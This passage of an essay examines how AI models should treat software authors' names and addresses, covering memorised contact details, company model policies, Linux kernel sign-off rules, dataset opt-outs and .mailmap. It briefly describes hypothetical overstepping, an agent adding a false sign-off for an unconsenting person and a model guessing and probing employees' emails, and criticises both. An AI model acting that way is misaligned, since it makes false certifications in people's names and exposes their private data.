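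A model adds the most risk beyond that of a search engine in this case, because it can still repeat Ada's old address from its training after she has removed it from her project's current files and search results have updated. The difference is smaller if the old details remain in a public commit history, as they often do, because a determined person can still find them there. But few people read ten-year-old commits, and a model might repeat the old name when someone simply asks who wrote the library.

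The leak studies can't measure this harm because Niu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues counted a detail only if they could still find it on GitHub. If Ada had deleted her old address everywhere on the site and a model then repeated it, they would have left it out along with addresses the model had invented. The people who tried hardest to remove their details are therefore the most likely to be missing from the results.

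To close this gap, researchers could use an open model, as Yang and colleagues did, and compare its output with its training data. They could then check which of the repeated names and addresses have since disappeared from public repositories. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

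## When a model should name an author

AI developers have to decide how their models treat authors' details before anyone has measured the harm well. The five views have more in common than one would expect from their arguments, because people can reach the same answer for different reasons.

### Verdicts on the four cases

In the contact request, someone who thinks published details are free to use would give Ada's address. Under contextual integrity, the model may also give it, since the message is about her code, but the project's issue tracker is preferable if there is one. European law leads to much the same answer, because it is hard to call a personal address necessary when a tracker would do. The argument for credit doesn't apply because the user isn't copying anything. Under a flat ban, the model withholds the address but can still point to the tracker. A link to a working tracker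 is therefore acceptable on every view. The dispute is about projects without one, where only the flat ban leaves the user with no way to report the bug.

If programmers are owed credit for their work, a model that copies Ada's code must print her name, but not necessarily her address. Contextual integrity supports printing the whole notice, because it has always accompanied the code. Under European law, the name is easy to justify because the user needs it to comply with the license. People who think published details are free to repeat have no objection to the notice, but their view is no reason to include it either. A strict ban removes both the name and the address, while a milder one removes only the address.

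Every view counts against putting Ada's name on a new file. Even the argument from publication supports only repeating what Ada published, and she never claimed to have written this file. The agreement is fairly robust because the reasons are independent. For example, someone who finds contextual integrity too vague can still object to false credit. Adding her name is acceptable if Ada asks an agent to put her usual header on her own work, because she is then the one claiming authorship.

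The views differ most on the person look-up. If published details are free to repeat, the model should answer. Contextual integrity counts against answering, since anyone may be asking. Under European law, the company has little to weigh against Ada's interests when the user gives no reason for asking. The flat ban requires a refusal. The argument for credit is again irrelevant.

| View | Contact request | Copied code | New file | Person look-up |
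|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published means free to use | Give the address | Notice allowed, not required | No support | Give the address |
| Context decides | Tracker first, then address | Print the notice | Against | Usually decline |
| Credit must be kept | No position | Print the name; address unsettled | Against | No position |
| European law still applies | Address if nothing else would do | Name allowed; address unsettled | Against | Hard to justify |
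| Never output identities | Tracker only | Omit both, or only the address | Against | Refuse |

### What decides the disagreements

Suppose the model copies Ada's function and prints "Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Example" with the license text, but leaves out her address. Ada gets her credit, and nobody can use the notice to write to her. A strict reader of the license may complain that half the line is missing, and a supporter of the strictest ban will still object to the name, but most other people have little left to disagree about.

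In the contact request, the source of the address matters more. A model might recall ada@example.org from training or read it in the project's instructions for reporting bugs. If Ada changes her address, only the answer read from the instructions will stay current. Reading a source isn't enough by itself, though, because an agent can just as easily read a ten-year-old commit.

The same name and address can also mean different things in different contexts. Above a function, they identify who wrote it, while in reply to a bare question about Ada, they are just a way to reach her. Context doesn't always help, as when drivers wrote to Daniel Stenberg about their cars, but it gives a reader some chance of understanding why the address is there.

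Whether the user asked is a poor guide on its own. A model should include the notice with copied code even if nobody asks, because the user may not know there is an author to credit. In the look-up, the user has asked, but a harasser would ask too. Whether the user asked matters more for the amount of mail Ada gets, because she will get more if a model suggests writing to the maintainer unprompted.

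### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not provide private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online." Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override this rule. What counts as private depends partly on context. In the examples, a model should give the phone number and email address of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal cell number, and it can list local real estate agents with their contact details.

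Ada's address as a maintainer is like the mayor's office address, in that people are supposed to use it for project business, so the contact request seems fine under this wording. The look-up is less clear, but Ada is a private individual and the user hasn't mentioned any role in which to reach her, which suggests declining.

In the closest example, a user wants the emails, home addresses, phone numbers and financial details of everyone at a company. In the approved answer, the model refuses to share the home addresses, phone numbers and financial details and suggests another way to start a business conversation. It doesn't mention the emails, so the example doesn't settle the question. In an answer that OpenAI disapproves of, the model guesses employees' email addresses from a pattern and sends test messages to see which ones bounce. A model that fills in a plausible address for Ada is also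 guessing, although it doesn't test the result.

Under the 2025 Spec, models should also cite sources for personal data when possible, which makes an address from the project's website preferable to one from memory. Models may also work with details the user has supplied, such as an alumni directory that the user wants turned into a spreadsheet. By the same reasoning, an agent can leave Ada's header unchanged while editing a file the user has given it. For copied code, the Spec contains only a general duty to respect creators and their intellectual property. Its examples are song lyrics and a paywalled news article, so developers have to work out what the duty means for license notices.

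OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the guidance now centers on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. The Linux kernel's rule against tagging people in a commit without their permission looks like such a norm. Another value is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty and so counts against inventing an author for a new file.

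In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice, though the new description of the highest-level rules puts more emphasis on preventing models from "exposing private personal information". Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A request for a programmer's public address, with no stated reason, is one such case.

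OpenAI describes its training more broadly elsewhere. On a page for consumers, it says it trains models to decline requests for private information about real people, "like addresses or contact information". In a separate document on privacy, it adds that its models may decline to give information even if it is publicly available. A model that applied this too literally would also refuse the contact request, even though Ada put her address in the header for that purpose.

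Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Claude should weigh privacy among many other values, and consider how likely and how reversible a harm is, whether the people at risk have agreed to it, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, then choose the response that works best across all of them.

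A false author line is deceptive, so the model shouldn't put one in the new file. The look-up is a harder case. If a thousand people asked for Ada's address without giving a reason, most would probably mean no harm, and they could find it themselves, which favors answering. But Ada hasn't agreed to the risk from the others, and she can't undo the disclosure. Many of the harmless users would do just as well with a link to her project's contact page, so the link looks like the better response, although a reasonable person could weigh these factors differently.

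An older privacy notice from Anthropic is stricter. It describes training Claude not to disclose or repeat personal data that the training set happened to include, "even if prompted". Read literally, this would stop the model from reciting Ada's copyright notice from memory, but not from copying it from a file it had just opened.

These documents describe what the companies intend, and models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

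### AI and sign-offs in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by" lines, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's guidance on AI-assisted patches to the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. In the guidance, which shipped with Linux 7.0, contributors are asked to mark these patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. One version of the kernel documentation gives the format as "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by the names of any specialized analysis tools. The version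 on the project's documentation site omits the tag but also bans AI sign-offs. The tag can record a model's part in the work without naming anyone who wasn't involved.

A sign-off needs a stricter rule than an ordinary credit because it is a personal statement. Suppose an agent writes a patch and ends the commit message with "Signed-off-by: Ada Example <ada@example.org>". That line means Ada certifies she had the right to submit the code. If she has never seen the patch, the sign-off is false, even if the code is original, correct and properly licensed. Someone who later investigates the rights to the code would be relying on a check she never made.

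An agent shouldn't add a sign-off for the person running it, even though it is fine for software to type the line. Git's own command "git commit -s" inserts it from the user's settings, but when Ada runs that command, she has decided to certify a particular patch. An agent that runs it at the end of a task does so before she has read the result. She might read and approve the patch later, but a maintainer who sees only the finished commit can't tell whether she did. The kernel's rule requires her to add the line herself, which gives her at least one occasion to think about what she is certifying.

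An agent that moves an existing patch to an older version of the kernel should keep the sign-offs already on the patch, because they record certifications that people really made. The person who submits the moved patch then adds their own sign-off.

The kernel's rules also cover a case similar to the contact request. An AI assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, then use the get_maintainer.pl script to find the right maintainers and mailing lists. The assistant "must never send anything itself", so a person has to review the report and decide whether to send it. According to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

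The kernel's developers therefore want AI tools to look up maintainers' addresses for this purpose, using a source that the project controls. They deal with the volume of mail by requiring better reports. The script mainly reads the kernel's current list of maintainers. If no entry matches the file, by default it searches the past year's commit history, which can turn up people who made only a passing change to that code.

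### Authors who want their code left out

An author may prefer not to be in the training data at all. Authors can opt out of The Stack, the BigCode dataset used to train StarCoder. Ada can enter her GitHub username into a web tool, see which of her repositories the dataset includes and ask BigCode to remove them. BigCode then leaves them out of the next version. The dataset's terms also require people who have downloaded it to update to the newest usable version, so her repositories can be removed from their copies too, if they follow the terms.

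The tool looks only for repositories under Ada's account, so it won't find copies of her ring buffer in other people's projects. It also excludes whole repositories, which is too much for someone who is happy for models to learn from her code and objects only to the address at the top. A request that arrives after training doesn't change the finished model and can only keep her repositories out of the data for later ones.

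Removing a repository is harder for Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, than for a dataset curator, because the archive exists to preserve the record. The archive was the source for the second version of The Stack. In a 2023 statement on language models, Software Heritage asked for ways to let authors exclude their archived code before training begins, where possible. An exclusion made after training would come too late for that model.

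### Authors who change their names

Software Heritage identifies archived commits by hashes, as Git does, so old names are just as hard to change there. An author can instead ask the archive to display a new name in place of an old one, while the original record stays unchanged. This hides the old name from people who browse the archive, but not from anyone who already has a copy of the original history, including an AI company.

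Git's .mailmap file works in a similar way for a single project. If Ada once published under the name Ada Sample, she could add this line:

```
Ada Example <ada@example.org> Ada Sample <ada.sample@example.org>
```

The first name and address are current, and the second pair is from the old commits. Git's log command then shows the current pair, but the commits don't change.

However, the file publishes the connection between the two names. This may not bother someone who changed her name when she married, but for a transgender developer, or someone hiding from a former partner, the line puts in one place the information they most want people to forget. Ada can leave out her old name and match on her old address alone, but that address also contains the name. In 2021, a Git contributor proposed letting projects store a hash of the old details instead. This offers little protection, because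 anyone with the history could hash every name and address in it and look for a match.

A .mailmap file can reveal an author's former name to an AI model or hide it. A model trained on the file as ordinary text may learn that Ada Example used to be Ada Sample. But an agent that runs Git's log command in a repository with the file sees only her current name, while an agent that reads the raw commits sees the old one. Developers of coding agents could therefore avoid some mistakes with little effort by having their agents read the history through .mailmap and mention a former name only when the task requires it.

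None of these tools changes a model that has already learned the old name. If the model runs on a company's servers, Ada has to ask the company to remove it. OpenAI lets users request the removal of verifiable personal data from its models' outputs, and Anthropic publishes a notice about training that covers the privacy rights of people who don't use its services. Ada would probably have to tell the company both names. If anyone can download the model, she can't get the old name removed from copies people already have.

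### Testing a rule

A developer could base a rule on the points most of the views share. The model would name authors alongside the code they wrote, take the names from a checked source, and give an address only if it is the project's current contact.

When a user asks how to contact a project, the model opens the project's page and gives the tracker or address listed there. Someone who pretends to have found a bug gets only what the project shows every visitor, so the model doesn't need to detect the lie. This is less reassuring if Ada is the sole maintainer and lists her own email address, but she can change the listing, and models that check it will use the updated version.

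For copied code, the model finds the original file and prints Ada's name with the license. It leaves out her address unless the project still lists it as a contact. This limit on addresses should apply only to notices that the model writes out in an answer. An agent should leave existing headers alone when it copies a whole file between folders, since deleting half of a copyright line could break the license.

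If the model can't find a source, it names nobody and warns the user that the code may come from an existing project. Ada then loses credit even when the model would have named her correctly. People who put credit first can fairly object, but the alternative is to print unchecked names, some of which will be wrong.

The model adds no author line to the new file unless the user supplies one, and it leaves any sign-off to the person who submits the code. In the look-up, the model doesn't give Ada's address, but it can give the project's contact if the user mentions her library. An old colleague who has lost touch with her therefore has to write through the project or find her another way, and Ada may miss a message she would have wanted.

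The rule works worst for an author who has changed her name. Suppose Ada published the ring buffer as Ada Sample, and someone else copied it into a project she doesn't control. She later changed her name and updated it in her own repository. When a user working in the other project asks an agent to reuse the function, the agent finds "Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Sample" in the file and prints it. The agent has followed the rule exactly, since she wrote the code and it checked a source and gave no address, but it has shown a stranger her former name.

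Leaving the name out would deny Ada credit and might break the license. Replacing it with her current name could let anyone who compares the two files connect the two names, and would alter a notice without her permission. The best fix is to find the original project and copy the function from there, with the notice as she now wants it. That works only if the copy leads back to her repository and the repository still exists. Otherwise the agent can't know that anything is wrong. A developer can make an exception for authors who have asked for a different name, but would have to keep a record of the old name to recognize it.
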